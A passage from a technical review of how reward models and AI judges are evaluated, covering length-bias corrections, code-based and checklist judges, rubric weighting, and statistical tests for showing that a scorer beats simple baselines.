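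In the last stage, the reward model is trained again with the usual penalty for ranking preference pairs wrongly, plus a penalty on the correlation between its rewards and the curve's predictions. Training alternates between the curve and the reward model every eight steps, so that the curve is updated as the bias changes. The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs from Anthropic's preference data. The preferred response is the longer one in 58% of these pairs.

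| Reward model | All pairs | Preferred response longer | Preferred response shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemma2-9B, FiMi-RM | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

The correction hardly changed overall accuracy, but it shrank the gap between the two groups from 24 points to 8 for Qwen and from 33 to 3 for Gemma.

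The corrected reward models were also better at choosing among eight responses. With Qwen, the average length of the chosen response fell from 148 tokens to 125, while its win rate against the starting chatbot, unadjusted for length, rose from 73.8% to 76.4%. GPT-4 was the judge, and if it favours long answers, the win rate rose despite that bias. The unadjusted win rate rose in all four experiments, which covered two base models and two ways of using the reward.

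Huang and colleagues leave the reward model alone and correct its scores afterwards. They assume that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bonus that depends only on length:

score = true reward + bonus(length)

Local regression estimates the bonus at a given length by fitting a line to the scores of responses of about that length, with the closest lengths weighted most. It needs no human labels. Suppose a 300-character response scores 2.0 and a 900-character response scores 2.6, while the typical scores at those lengths are 1.1 and 2.0. Subtracting the typical scores leaves 0.9 and 0.6, so the shorter response now ranks higher.

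The method is correct only if longer responses are, on average, no better than shorter ones. If they are better, the typical score should rise with length, and subtracting it removes real differences in quality. Huang and colleagues state this assumption and offer a setting that removes only part of the length bonus, but a user can't tell from the scores alone how much to keep.

Local regression raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 3.1 points across 33 reward models, according to the paper's chart. The paper's text instead attributes that figure to a variant that also subtracts a fixed penalty. The changes ranged from a loss of about one point to a gain of about nine. RewardBench is a favourable test for this method because the longer response there is usually the wrong one, so weakening a preference for length should raise accuracy on it even if that preference suits other data.

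The training results are more convincing because the tests did not rely on a judge that might favour long or short text. Huang and colleagues trained two chatbots with direct preference optimisation, using either original or corrected rewards, then tested them on eight benchmarks with checkable answers, such as school maths and multiple-choice science. Llama-3-8B averaged 62.7 before training, 60.5 after training on one reward model's original scores and 61.9 after training on the corrected ones. In all four pairings of chatbot and reward model, training on the corrected scores reduced performance less than training on the original ones.

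Simply subtracting 0.001 points per character worked nearly as well as local regression. It gave the same Llama chatbot an average of 61.8 and a length-controlled win rate of 50.0%, compared with 51.4% for local regression and 41.8% for the original rewards. It also gained 2.2 points on RewardBench. The penalty was less dependable for ranking chatbots, because reward models use different scales and a penalty that suits one can be too small to affect another.

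### When the correction goes too far

The length-only reweighting in *Patterning in Practice*, mentioned earlier, was a control for the paper's main method. That method weights each training pair by its estimated effect on RM-Bench, while the control uses only the difference in length. These are the accuracies from a single training run of each:

| Training data | Easy (correct answer more elaborate) | Same style | Hard (correct answer plainer) | RewardBench 2 |
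|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Weighted pair by pair | 74.0% | 68.7% | 54.3% | 72.5% |
| Weighted by length only | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 64.6% |

A reward model that ignored style would do about equally well on the easy and hard pairs. The original model was 46 points better on the easy pairs, and the length-only model was 26 points better on the hard ones, so the control replaced one length bias with a smaller one in the opposite direction. The control also lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 9.4 points, so the 30-point gain on hard pairs is not evidence of a better reward model.

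The formula for the weights largely explains this. An ordinary pair has a weight of 1. For all but the most extreme pairs, the control lowered the weight by about 2.5 for each standard deviation by which the preferred response's lead in length exceeded the average. Many weights therefore fell below zero, and the paper handles negative weights by swapping the labels. In those pairs, the reward model was trained to prefer the shorter response, which had originally been rejected.

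Even the more selective method lowered accuracy where length and quality go together. Some RM-Bench questions sound alarming but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The right response answers the question, and the wrong one is often a brief refusal. On the easy pairs of this type, average accuracy across five training runs fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

The paper traces much of the loss in accuracy to 2,112 of the 74,508 training pairs, in which the rejected response was a short refusal. The method had given these pairs little weight or reversed them, much as it had other pairs whose preferred response was longer. Resetting their weights to 1 restored accuracy to 83.0% and kept the gain on hard pairs. In these pairs, the longer response is better because it contains the answer.

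### What does controlling for length change?

Every correction here estimates which response people would prefer if both were the same length, instead of which one they do prefer. The two answers can differ without either being wrong. Suppose people choose chatbot A over chatbot B 60% of the time, and the length-adjusted figure is 50%. Someone who wants to know whether A's responses are better or only longer should look at the 50%, as should someone who plans to hold both chatbots to the same word limit.

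Someone who chooses A will get its answers at their natural length. If A wins because it explains steps that B leaves out, the extra length is part of what people want, and the 50% understates how much they would like A. Dubois and colleagues treat length as an unwanted way for the chatbot to affect the verdict, but removing that effect also removes credit for any quality that depends on having room to explain.

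The adjustment can also be wrong in the other direction. A reader short of time may prefer B because it gives the same answer in half the words. The adjusted win rate excludes this advantage because it compares answers as if they were equally long.

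## Can readable programs and checklists replace a trained scorer?

If a short scoring program favours long answers, anyone can find the line of code that adds the bonus and delete it, whereas researchers have to work out the same bias in a reward model from its scores. Language models can now write scoring programs that match some AI judges at a small fraction of the cost. The strongest judges are still more accurate, partly because the programs miss good answers with unexpected wording. Checklists can capture more of what people like, but a language model usually has to decide whether a response passes each item, and nobody can read how it decides.

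### Writing a judge as code

Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala (2025) introduced PAJAMA in *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge*. They asked GPT-4o to write its grading logic as Python functions that take a question and a response and return a score, instead of having a language model grade every response. They collected 52 of these programs, based on six criteria such as structure, relevance and readability. A structure program might count headings and linking words like "therefore", while a relevance program might measure how many words the response shares with the question. The finished programs run on an ordinary computer without further calls to GPT-4o.

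The programs for factuality and safety are only partly readable because they pass the text to small trained language models. A reader can see in the code which model does the checking, but not how that model works.

Each program votes for the response it scores higher. A majority vote would count good and bad programs equally, so PAJAMA uses weak supervision to weight the votes. This method estimates each program's accuracy from how often the programs agree with one another, so it doesn't need labels.

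Suppose three programs are right 80%, 70% and 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The first and second will agree on 62% of pairs, the first and third on 56%, and the second and third on 54%. If we know only these three agreement rates, and that each program beats guessing, we can calculate the three accuracies. In a weighted vote, the best weight for a program with accuracy p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which gives 1.39, 0.85 and 0.41. The first weight is larger than the other two combined, so the weighted vote follows the first program even when the other two disagree with it, whereas a majority vote would follow the other two.

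The method's weak point is that it assumes the programs make mistakes independently. Two programs that both reward length will often agree even when they are wrong, so weak supervision can overestimate their accuracy. Still, on Prometheus, one of the datasets Huang and colleagues used, weighting all 52 programs gave 82.2% accuracy, which was 5.2% better than a majority vote. With only three programs, accuracy was about 59%.

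### How close do programs come to AI judges?

The 2025 paper tested the programs by training small reward models on their verdicts and comparing them with reward models trained on the verdicts of OpenAI's models. The programs cost about five cents to write, while the AI verdicts would have cost between $133 and $300 per dataset.

The paper's headline result is that the program-trained models scored higher on Chat-Hard, a difficult part of RewardBench, for two of three datasets. But for one of those two, the scores were 40.6% and 38.4%, both worse than guessing. The program-trained models scored 11 to 28 points lower on ordinary chat and 21 to 28 points lower on reasoning.

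In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) rebuilt PAJAMA with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote 80 programs from ten sets of criteria. They also used 500 labelled pairs from each dataset to discard programs that did worse than guessing and keep the best of the rest. Each remaining program abstains when the two scores it gives a pair are too close.

Committees of fewer than 20 programs averaged 78.1% accuracy across five sets of preference pairs. They matched the accuracy of OLMo-2-13B, an open language model with 13 billion parameters, and ran 47 times as fast. GPT-5 with reasoning reached 85.7% but took about ten seconds per pair.

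Programs and AI judges also work well together. When the committee was unsure, a small language model could decide instead. With OLMo-3-7B in this role, accuracy rose to 82.2%, and judging was more than twice as fast as using OLMo-3-7B for every pair. For most of the small models, accuracy peaked when they handled between 32% and 42% of the pairs. Sending them more pairs lowered accuracy, so the programs must have been better than these models on some of the remaining pairs.

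The main comparison lacks a length baseline. Eight programs reached 88.8% accuracy on Prometheus, but a word count might also do well there. GPT-4 supplied the original training labels for Prometheus and JudgeLM, another of the datasets. If GPT-4 also labelled the test pairs, accuracy on those two datasets measures agreement with GPT-4.

Huang and colleagues also trained reward models on 20,000 pairs labelled either by programs, for about $7, or by GPT-4, for about $300 to $360. On RewardBench, the program-trained models averaged 55.8% with one dataset and 61.6% with the other, compared with 52.2% and 57.5% for the GPT-4-trained models. None of these is a good score, since always choosing the shorter response is right about 56% of the time by Nandakishore's count.

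Readable code made one bias easier to reduce. Adding formatting, such as emojis, to one of two equally good responses changed the committee's verdict in 23% of cases. A coding agent then removed the programs' bonuses for numbered lists, bullets and headings that end in a colon, and the figure fell to 14%. The formatted response still won 53% of the time, up from 49% before the edit, so deleting the bonuses didn't completely fix the problem.

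Programs can also avoid favouring whichever response comes first, because they score each one separately. Swapping the order never changed the 2026 committee's verdict, but it changed the 2025 committee's verdict 14% of the time, probably because each program always broke ties in favour of the second response.

### Writing new programs for every search

PAJAMA's programs have to work for any question, so they check for general signs of quality. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026) instead had Claude Opus 5.5 write new programs for each search query. Their system, ExecJudges, grades how relevant a text is to the query, usually from 0 to 3. They compared its grades with those of trained assessors from NIST, the US standards agency.

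For the query "when was the salvation army founded", one program looks for the organization's name and for a sentence that mentions founding together with 1865 or 1878. The program uses evidence like this to decide whether the passage is on the subject, contains some answer, contains an exact answer, and is mainly about the query. A fixed rule turns these four yes-or-no answers into a grade. Claude writes three programs independently, and the final grade is the average of their grades, rounded down.

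The years are in the code because Claude already knew the answer when it wrote the program, which is in effect an answer key. A single program for all queries did much worse. Its agreement was lower than that of a regression on word-matching features, which was already 0.20 to 0.47 below the query-specific programs.

These figures are Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when two sets of grades match perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Large differences in grade lower it more than small ones. The table compares the programs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which graded up to 100 passages at a time. In the last two columns, the programs and Claude also had 16 NIST-graded passages for each query.

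| Collection | Programs | Sonnet | Programs, 16 labels | Sonnet, 16 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web passages, 2019 | 0.613 | 0.559 | 0.756 | 0.626 |
| Web passages, 2020 | 0.483 | 0.496 | 0.649 | 0.531 |
| Web passages, 2021 | 0.653 | 0.635 | 0.750 | 0.713 |
| Web passages, 2022 | 0.549 | 0.542 | 0.702 | 0.591 |
| Web passages, 2023 | 0.490 | 0.538 | 0.607 | 0.604 |
| Robust04 (longer documents) | 0.392 | 0.482 | 0.424 | 0.473 |
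| TREC-COVID (longer documents) | 0.508 | 0.679 | 0.626 | 0.678 |

Without labels, the programs roughly match Sonnet on web passages up to 2022 and do worse on the other three collections. Agichtein and colleagues developed the method on the 2019 and 2020 passages and adjusted it after a trial on those from 2021, so the later collections are a fairer test. When Sonnet graded one text at a time, it did significantly better than the programs without labels on all three collections tested, including the 2022 passages.

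The gain from 16 labels may be hard to get in practice. Agichtein and colleagues chose the labelled passages to cover every grade about equally, which requires knowing the grades beforehand. When they instead used the top three passages from a keyword search, agreement hardly changed.

Writing the programs costs $0.17 to $0.49 per query and running them costs almost nothing, so they are cheaper than Sonnet once a query has more than about 200 to 350 texts to grade.

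The programs' most serious errors were missing relevant passages. On the 2019 and 2020 collections, the unlabelled programs gave a zero to more than a quarter of the passages that NIST had given the top grade. For the query "what is cold bridging", every program looked for "cold bridge", "heat bridge" or "thermal bridge". One good passage scored zero because it instead told readers to think of anything in a wall that isn't insulation "as a bridge". Sonnet gave it the same grade as the NIST assessor did. But for a query about the name for a baby nurse, Sonnet gave a grade of 2 to an irrelevant passage that said the name Fatima means "baby's nurse", a mistake that the programs avoided.

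A person can at least see why a program failed. One program accepts an article about whale watching in California only if it names Californian places at least half as often as places elsewhere. An assessor might call that rule arbitrary and change it. A website owner who read the code could add a list of Californian towns to pass the rule, a risk that Agichtein and colleagues raised but did not test.

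ExecJudges also needs a strong language model to write the code. When the open model GPT-OSS-120B wrote it, the unlabelled programs' agreement was never above 0.486 on the 2019 to 2021 collections.

### How much of people's taste can be written down?

A program may fail because it is badly written or because no code can capture the relevant quality. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of people's preferences the best programs and written criteria can capture.

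CreativePreferences is a dataset of 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgments, with 42 prediction tasks in coding, maths, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. The judgments come from decisions people had made before the study, such as whether a conference accepted a paper, which stories an editor chose for a "best of" list, and how many upvotes a joke received.

For each task, Spangher and colleagues compared three models:

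- The first sees only the results of programs, such as whether a change to some code makes a failing test pass.
- The second also sees rubric scores from a language model, for criteria such as whether the author explains what changed and why.
- The third, the full model, is Llama 3.1 8B trained on the text itself, usually along with the scores.

Four automated methods produced the criteria. One shows a language model some texts and their outcomes and asks what might explain the difference. The first two models used a language model trained to combine the scores. But simpler ways of combining the rubric scores, including ordinary logistic regression, were about as accurate, so the model of programs and rubrics could have had readable weights with little loss of accuracy.

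The full model might do better only because it exploits something unrelated to quality, such as the time of day someone posted a story. Spangher and colleagues looked for these spurious features by scrambling the text to see whether the model could still predict the outcome. They also checked whether a suspicious feature still mattered after accounting for known ones. For example, first-person writing might seem to attract upvotes only because horror stories are popular and often use it. Finally, they asked a language model whether each feature measured quality.

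They then dealt with the spurious features in three ways. For the most common features, they compared only texts with similar values, such as stories of similar length. They deleted obvious giveaways, such as signatures and links. For the rest, they subtracted the part of a model's score that those features could predict.

The opposite worry is that the rubrics were missing good criteria that nobody had found yet. To estimate how much these would add, Spangher and colleagues used capture-recapture, which ecologists use to estimate the size of an animal population from how often they catch the same animals again. If a new round of searching mostly turns up criteria that earlier rounds already found, few are probably left. Their estimate is:

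value of undiscovered criteria ≤ G × μ / (1 − μ)

Here G is how much the last round improved the model, and μ is the share of that round's proposals that were new. If the last round raised AUC by 0.01 and 20% of its proposals were new, the undiscovered criteria should add at most 0.01 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.0025.

The formula assumes that the search finds valuable criteria first. To check this, Spangher and colleagues cut their searches short at 30 points and compared the limit with what later rounds added, and the limit held every time. But the estimate can't include a criterion that an experienced editor might name but the automated methods would never propose, just as capture-recapture can't count animals that never enter a trap.

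On upvotes for stories in the Reddit forum WritingPrompts, programs and rubrics reached an AUC of 0.607 with eight criteria and 0.665 with 144. The projected limit was 0.668, so more criteria would barely have helped. The full model reached 0.792. Spangher and colleagues measure each model's lead over guessing and divide one by the other:

share recovered = (0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 57%

This share may be too low. Removing spurious features lowered the full model's AUC by about 0.05, and the 0.792 appears to have been measured before that. If the full model's AUC were 0.74 and the rubric model's stayed the same, the share would be nearly 70%. Spangher and colleagues give a range equivalent to 57% to 66%.

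The table shows how much of the full model's lead over guessing programs and rubrics recovered together.

| Field | Share recovered | Individual tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | At least 85% | 72% to 92% |
| Maths | At least 85% | 74% to 92% |
| Law and journalism | At least 85% | – |
| Humour | About 85% | About 85% for joke upvotes |
| Fiction | 61% to 66% | 57% for story upvotes, all of it for "best of" lists |
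| Peer review | 61% to 66% | 58% for citations, 61% for acceptance, 64% for prizes |

Programs alone recovered 13% to 80%, depending on the task. They did worst on humour, where they recovered about a third of what programs and rubrics recovered together. A language model can apparently recognise misdirection in a joke, but it's hard to write code that does. Programs can also measure the wrong thing. In maths, correctness checks barely beat guessing at predicting which answer a questioner would accept, with an AUC of at most 0.55. Written criteria, such as whether the argument is brief, clear and free of logical jumps, reached about 0.65.

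These percentages are shares of what an 8-billion-parameter model could predict, not of everything people value. A better text model would lower all of them unless the rubrics also improved.

The gap also affected which texts the models chose. In 16 tasks, people had picked from a group of competing texts, such as the answers to one question. In 13 of these tasks, the full model's top choice matched theirs more often than the rubric model's did. Its advantage was 17 percentage points for highly cited papers, 11 for accepted papers, and about 6 for upvoted stories. When the two models chose different papers in the citation task, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the rubric model.

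To find out what the criteria missed, two people read texts that the full model rated much higher than the rubric model did. They often noticed clear writing, a twist or a new idea. It's hard to judge from one text alone whether an idea is new. The full model had trained on many texts from the same field, which may have helped.

Spangher and colleagues also had the models rank a mix of human-written and AI-generated stories. The rubric model favoured rising tension and dialogue, while the full model favoured rhythm, subtext and a distinctive voice. A chatbot trained on the rubric might therefore lose some of the qualities the full model favoured, but nobody has trained one to check, and no people rated the generated stories.

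### Do better weights improve a checklist?

A checklist needs some way to combine its items. If v is 1 when a response passes an item and 0 when it fails, and the weights w add up to 1, the usual score is:

score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ

Most systems give every checklist item the same weight. The statistical case for equal weights is strongest when all the features are useful, but a checklist can include trivial items or several versions of the same one. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the capital of France. If the three equally weighted items are a correct answer, a heading and a friendly closing, a plain correct answer scores 1/3, while a wrong answer with the other two scores 2/3.

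Yang and colleagues ask a language model which item matters more in each pair on the list. They ask in both orders and count only the preferences that stay the same. The preferred item should then get a fixed multiple of the other's weight, such as three times. If correctness is preferred to both other items and those two tie, the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the correct answer now wins by 0.6 to 0.4.

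With more items, the comparisons may not be fully consistent. The method then takes compromise weights from the principal eigenvector of the table of comparisons. If the comparisons contradict one another too much, for example by ranking A above B, B above C and C above A, the language model makes them again.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, weight each item by how certain the language model seems to be about it. They ask the model in six different wordings whether the response passes the item, take a vote, and compare the split with the splits on about 2,000 earlier judgments that have reference labels. A unanimous vote gives the item a weight of 1. In a four-to-two vote, the average answer is a third of the way from the winning side to the losing one. If 15% of the earlier judgments were at least that far from their labels, the item gets a weight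 of about 0.15. The weights are then scaled to add up to 1.

Neither method learns its weights from people's preferences, as a regression would. Learning them would be difficult because each prompt usually has its own checklist. Pan and colleagues' weights can even differ between two responses to the same prompt, which makes the scores harder to follow.

The table shows the gain in pairwise accuracy over equal weights, in percentage points. Pan and colleagues tested three language models, so their columns show ranges. Their full method also votes over six wordings, and the last column compares that method with an equally weighted checklist that uses the same votes.

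| Benchmark | Weights by importance | Weights by certainty, with voting | Certainty weights alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 2.4 | 1.5 to 2.8 | 1.7 to 2.3 |
| ResearchQA | 2.9 | 5.0 to 8.3 | 3.5 to 5.9 |
| JudgeBench | 2.1 | Not tested | Not tested |
| RM-Bench (chat only in the first column) | 2.9 | 2.6 to 6.3 | 2.4 to 5.6 |
| RewardBench, Chat-Hard | 1.3 | 2.8 to 4.4 | 1.3 to 2.9 |
| RewardBench 2, Precise-IF | 4.2 | 3.9 to 13.4 | 2.8 to 7.7 |

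Most of these gains are modest. They are larger than the gain of about one point from the best weights in the earlier worked example, presumably because some checklist items are trivial or redundant. The 13.4-point gain is an outlier, and nearly six points of it came from voting.

Part of the gain may also come from breaking ties. Equal weights produce a tie whenever two responses pass the same number of items, and both papers count a tie as half right. If a fifth of pairs tie and the new weights rank 60% of them correctly, accuracy rises by two points even if no other verdict changes.

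The method of choosing weights matters too. When Yang and colleagues asked a language model for all the weights at once, accuracy changed by less than one point in either direction on every benchmark. They also chose two settings of their own method separately for each benchmark, which may inflate its results. When other language models checked the items, the method's gains ranged from 0.3 to 4.6 points on the three benchmarks in their main comparison.

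The choice of items can matter far more than the weights, which is consistent with Dawes's view. Pan and colleagues replaced RubricBench's human-audited checklists with ones written by a language model. With equal weights, accuracy fell by 24 to 28 points, in one case to 50.1%, which is no better than guessing. Using Pan and colleagues' weights instead recovered only about one point. On ResearchQA, the same change of checklists lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 points.

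Better weights may help more in training. Pan and colleagues trained two chatbots on checklist scores and tested them on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. One chatbot's accuracy was 65.7% with certainty weights and 55.1% with equal weights, and the other's was 50.0% and 33.3%. The answers are checkable, so bias in an AI judge can't explain these differences. Yang and colleagues also found that training improved results, by about three to four points in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, but an AI judge decides those wins.

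### Readable weights, opaque measurements

A scorer measures features of a response and then combines the measurements. In a program that counts founding dates, anyone can inspect both steps. When a language model fills in a checklist, readers can see that "gives concrete examples" has a weight of 0.2, but not why a response passed that item. If the model passes longer responses more often, part of that 0.2 is a weight on length. Reading the weights wouldn't reveal this, so each item needs the kind of counterfactual test that researchers use on a whole judge.

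*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) describes a readable scorer for replies on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed their mind. A language model compared pairs of exchanges and described how they differed, which produced 29 features, such as concrete illustrations and a confrontational tone. A language model then scored each reply from 0 to 10 on every feature, and a regression used the scores to predict which of two replies had changed the poster's mind.

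| Predictor | Accuracy on 800 pairs |
|---|---|
| 3,205 hand-built features | 63.8% |
| 29 discovered features | 62.6% |
| The 16 most reliable of those | 62.1% |
| Embeddings (numbers nobody can interpret) | 61.6% |
| Word count | 59.3% |
| AI judge, asked directly | 56.9% |

The discovered features did about as well as the embeddings, so using readable features lost little or no accuracy here. But the discovered features beat word count by only about three points, which could be chance with 800 pairs. Word count did at least as well as the AI judge, although the judge, unlike the other methods, had no past results to learn from.

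Readable features can also supplement a reward model instead of replacing it. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, tested ten language models as reward models on Anthropic's preference pairs, with and without four extra features. The features were the response's length, whether it was a refusal, how toxic it was, and how similar in meaning it was to the prompt. Pairwise accuracy rose by 7 to 11 points for every model. These are the results for the best one, a version of the DeBERTa language model:

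| Input | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text only | 72% |
| Text and refusal | 74% |
| Text and length | 75% |
| Text and similarity | 77% |
| Text and toxicity | 78% |
| Text and all four features | 83% |

Toxicity and similarity helped most, but their scores come from other trained models. Length and refusal can be measured by a short program, but length added only three points and refusal only two.

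These gains are surprisingly large. The text already contains all the information behind the four features, and Oprea and Bâra found that each feature had only a weak effect on its own. On average, the preferred texts were only about 16 characters longer than the rejected ones, out of more than 900. The 83% is also well above the 66% to 70% that ordinary reward models reached on Anthropic's pairs in the FiMi-RM study, though the test pairs may differ. Other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it. They could also test an equally weighted sum of the four features alone, since every version that Oprea and Bâra compared included the text.

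## What should a scorer have to show before it counts as better?

A scorer counts as better if it beats the strongest simple baseline that anyone could reasonably build, on the same cases and by more than chance would explain. It should also remain accurate on cases where the baseline's shortcut gives the wrong answer, and after a developer has used its scores for training or selection. A scorer can pass some of these tests and fail others.

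Most of the steps below use one invented example, a test set of 1,000 preference pairs. Picking the longer response gives the right answer on 600 pairs (60%), and a new scorer is right on 700 (70%).

### Tuning both on the same data

Developers usually put far more work into their scorer than into the baseline, so part of the scorer's lead may only reflect that effort. For a fair comparison, they should fit both to the same training pairs, choose the settings of both on a second set of pairs, and report the results of both on a third. Even a length baseline has settings, such as whether it favors longer or shorter answers and the number of words after which extra length stops counting.

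The third set is necessary because the best of many settings looks good partly by luck. If someone tries 20 worthless rules on 100 pairs, the best will be right about 59% of the time on average. With 10,000 pairs, it will be right about 51% of the time. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) blended the scores of a cheap judge and an expensive one. The blend reached 83.2% on the examples they used to tune it but 80.2% on new ones, while the expensive judge alone got 81.5%.

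All the responses to one prompt should go into the same set, whether training or held-out. Otherwise, a trained scorer can gain an advantage over a word count by memorising which response won. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) kept them together when testing reward models that adapt to individual users. LoRe, an earlier method of this kind, ranked 99.5% of its training pairs correctly but only 61% of the held-out pairs, compared with 64% for the general reward model it started from.

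### How a leak can imitate success

Testing on held-out data does not expose a flaw that runs through the whole dataset. LoRe's published code stored each preferred response as ordinary text and each rejected response as a Python list, so the rejected responses reached the model inside brackets and quotation marks. A model could rank nearly every pair correctly, including the held-out pairs, just by detecting the brackets.

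With this flaw, held-out accuracy was about 98%. When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses the same way, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than the general reward model. The LoRe team told them that the bug had affected the published figures.

The code also loaded the wrong weights for its baseline, taking them from elsewhere in the network instead of from the layer that turns the general reward model's internal state into a score. The new method was therefore not compared with the reward model, and the other mistake had inflated its accuracy.

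A length baseline might have missed the leak, but a small classifier that counts punctuation marks would have scored almost 100%. When a baseline that crude scores that high, the most likely explanation is a fault in the data.

Ties can cause a similar problem. In Lail and Markham's copy of RewardBench 2, the correct response is always the first of the four. Their simplest judge gave the top score to more than one response in 20.4% of cases. Code that settled ties by taking the first response could have raised the judge's accuracy from 71.7% to as much as 92.1%. They avoided this by counting every tie as wrong.

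### Testing the difference

Only the pairs on which the scorer and the baseline disagree can distinguish them. In the example, they divide the 1,000 pairs like this:

| | Length right | Length wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer right | 540 | 160 |
| Scorer wrong | 60 | 240 |

McNemar's test compares the two cells in which exactly one of them is right:

z = (160 − 60) / √(160 + 60) = 6.7

If the two were equally good, z would fall between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time, so luck can't plausibly explain this lead. The 95% interval for the lead is about 7 to 13 percentage points.

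Treating the two accuracies as if they came from separate samples ignores how much the scorer's and the baseline's mistakes overlap. Suppose a scorer gets 72% of 1,000 pairs right and a baseline gets 68% of the same pairs right. The separate-samples test gives a z of 1.95, just short of the usual threshold. The paired test gives 2.0 if they disagree on 400 pairs and 4.0 if they disagree on only 100.

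For measures such as AUC, a paired bootstrap can test whether one scorer is better than another. Lail and Markham drew 2,000 new samples from their test examples, with repeats allowed, and counted how often one judge beat the other on the same sample.

A paper that compares many scorers needs a stricter significance threshold. In 20 independent tests of worthless methods at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) ran 20 tests on each of two benchmarks, so they divided the threshold by 20.

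A statistically significant lead can also be too small to matter. Eldagla and colleagues found that the response with more words was preferred in 50.83% of 66,540 pairs. They report a p-value of 0.008, so the difference from 50% is probably real, but it is too small to make word count a useful way to pick the preferred response.

### Where does the lead come from?

Stratified accuracy divides the same table by column. Where length is right, the scorer gets 540 of 600 pairs, or 90%. Where length is wrong, it gets 160 of 400, or 40%. The overall figure is:

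0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%

The scorer beats length by ten points overall but does worse than chance on the cases where length gives the wrong answer. A scorer that ignored length could also reach 70% overall, with about 70% accuracy both where length is right and where it is wrong.

A gap between the groups isn't enough to prove a bias, because noisy labels can also produce a gap. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, about what we'd expect if each label had a 16% chance of being wrong. At that error rate, the longer response must really be better in about 649 of the 1,000 pairs for length to match 60% of the labels. Labelling errors would then move 106 of those pairs into the group where the shorter response is labelled as better, alongside 293 pairs that belong there.

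A perfect judge would match only those 293 labels out of 400, or 73%, and about 90% in the other group. The scorer in the example matches the labels as often as a perfect judge where length is right, but falls 33 points short where length is wrong. That shortfall is the evidence of a problem, and the 50-point gap between the scorer's results in the two groups overstates the problem.

### What does the scorer add?

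Incremental validity matters to someone who already has the simple features and is deciding whether to add the scorer. The scorer in the example chooses the longer response in 780 pairs and the shorter one in 220. When it chooses the shorter one, it is right 160 times, or 73%. Following it instead of always choosing the longer response therefore raises accuracy from 60% to 70%, so the scorer is a useful addition even though it does poorly when the shorter response is better.

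When people have given marks, a regression can measure the same thing. With two predictors, the squared correlation of their best combination with the marks is:

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

Here r₁ is the correlation between length and the marks, r₂ is the correlation between the scorer and the marks, and r₁₂ is the correlation between length and the scorer. Suppose r₁ is 0.40 and r₂ is 0.45. If r₁₂ is 0.9, adding the scorer to length raises the correlation with the marks from 0.40 to 0.45. A scorer with the same r₂ but an r₁₂ of only 0.3 raises it to 0.53.

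Developers can test parts of a scorer the same way. Eldagla and colleagues built a reward model with one part shared by all users and an adjustment for each user. Removing the adjustments changed held-out accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the whole improvement over the general reward model came from the shared part.

### Hiding and editing the input

Accuracy on unaltered pairs can't show what the scorer relied on. Suppose hiding the question lowers accuracy from 70% to 62%, when guessing would get 50%. The scorer still has 12 of its 20 points over guessing, and the researcher should find out how many of those 12 a careful person could also get without the question.

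A raw change in score from a counterfactual test means little until it is converted into the share of verdicts that would change. Suppose filler adds 0.3 points to a response, and score differences between responses follow a bell curve centered on zero. Padding the losing response would reverse about 45% of verdicts if the standard deviation of those differences is 0.5, but about 8% if it is 3.

### Sample size and human agreement

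Human agreement shows how far a scorer could improve on the baseline. If annotators' labels have the error rate estimated above, a perfect judge would reach about 84%. The scorer in the example covers 10 of the 24 points between the length baseline and that ceiling, or 42%. But the human figure is also an estimate, and on a small test it can be nearly as uncertain as the scorer's.

In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether language models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs in which one researcher felt strongly confident and scored the proposals at least two points apart. Claude Fable 5 had the best result, choosing that researcher's favourite 60% of the time. Its 95% interval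 is:

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 92) = 0.60 ± 0.10

The true figure could therefore be anywhere from about 50%, which is guessing, to about 70%. Fable 5 was also the best of 19 models. If 19 people tossed coins for all 92 pairs, the best of them would be right about 60% of the time on average. Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which is some evidence of real skill, but other models didn't improve consistently with longer reasoning.

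Even this interval is too narrow, because the 92 pairs come from only 50 proposals. Some proposals appear in ten pairs, so one unusual score can affect ten labels. If the pairs carry only as much information as 46 independent ones, the interval runs from 46% to 74%.

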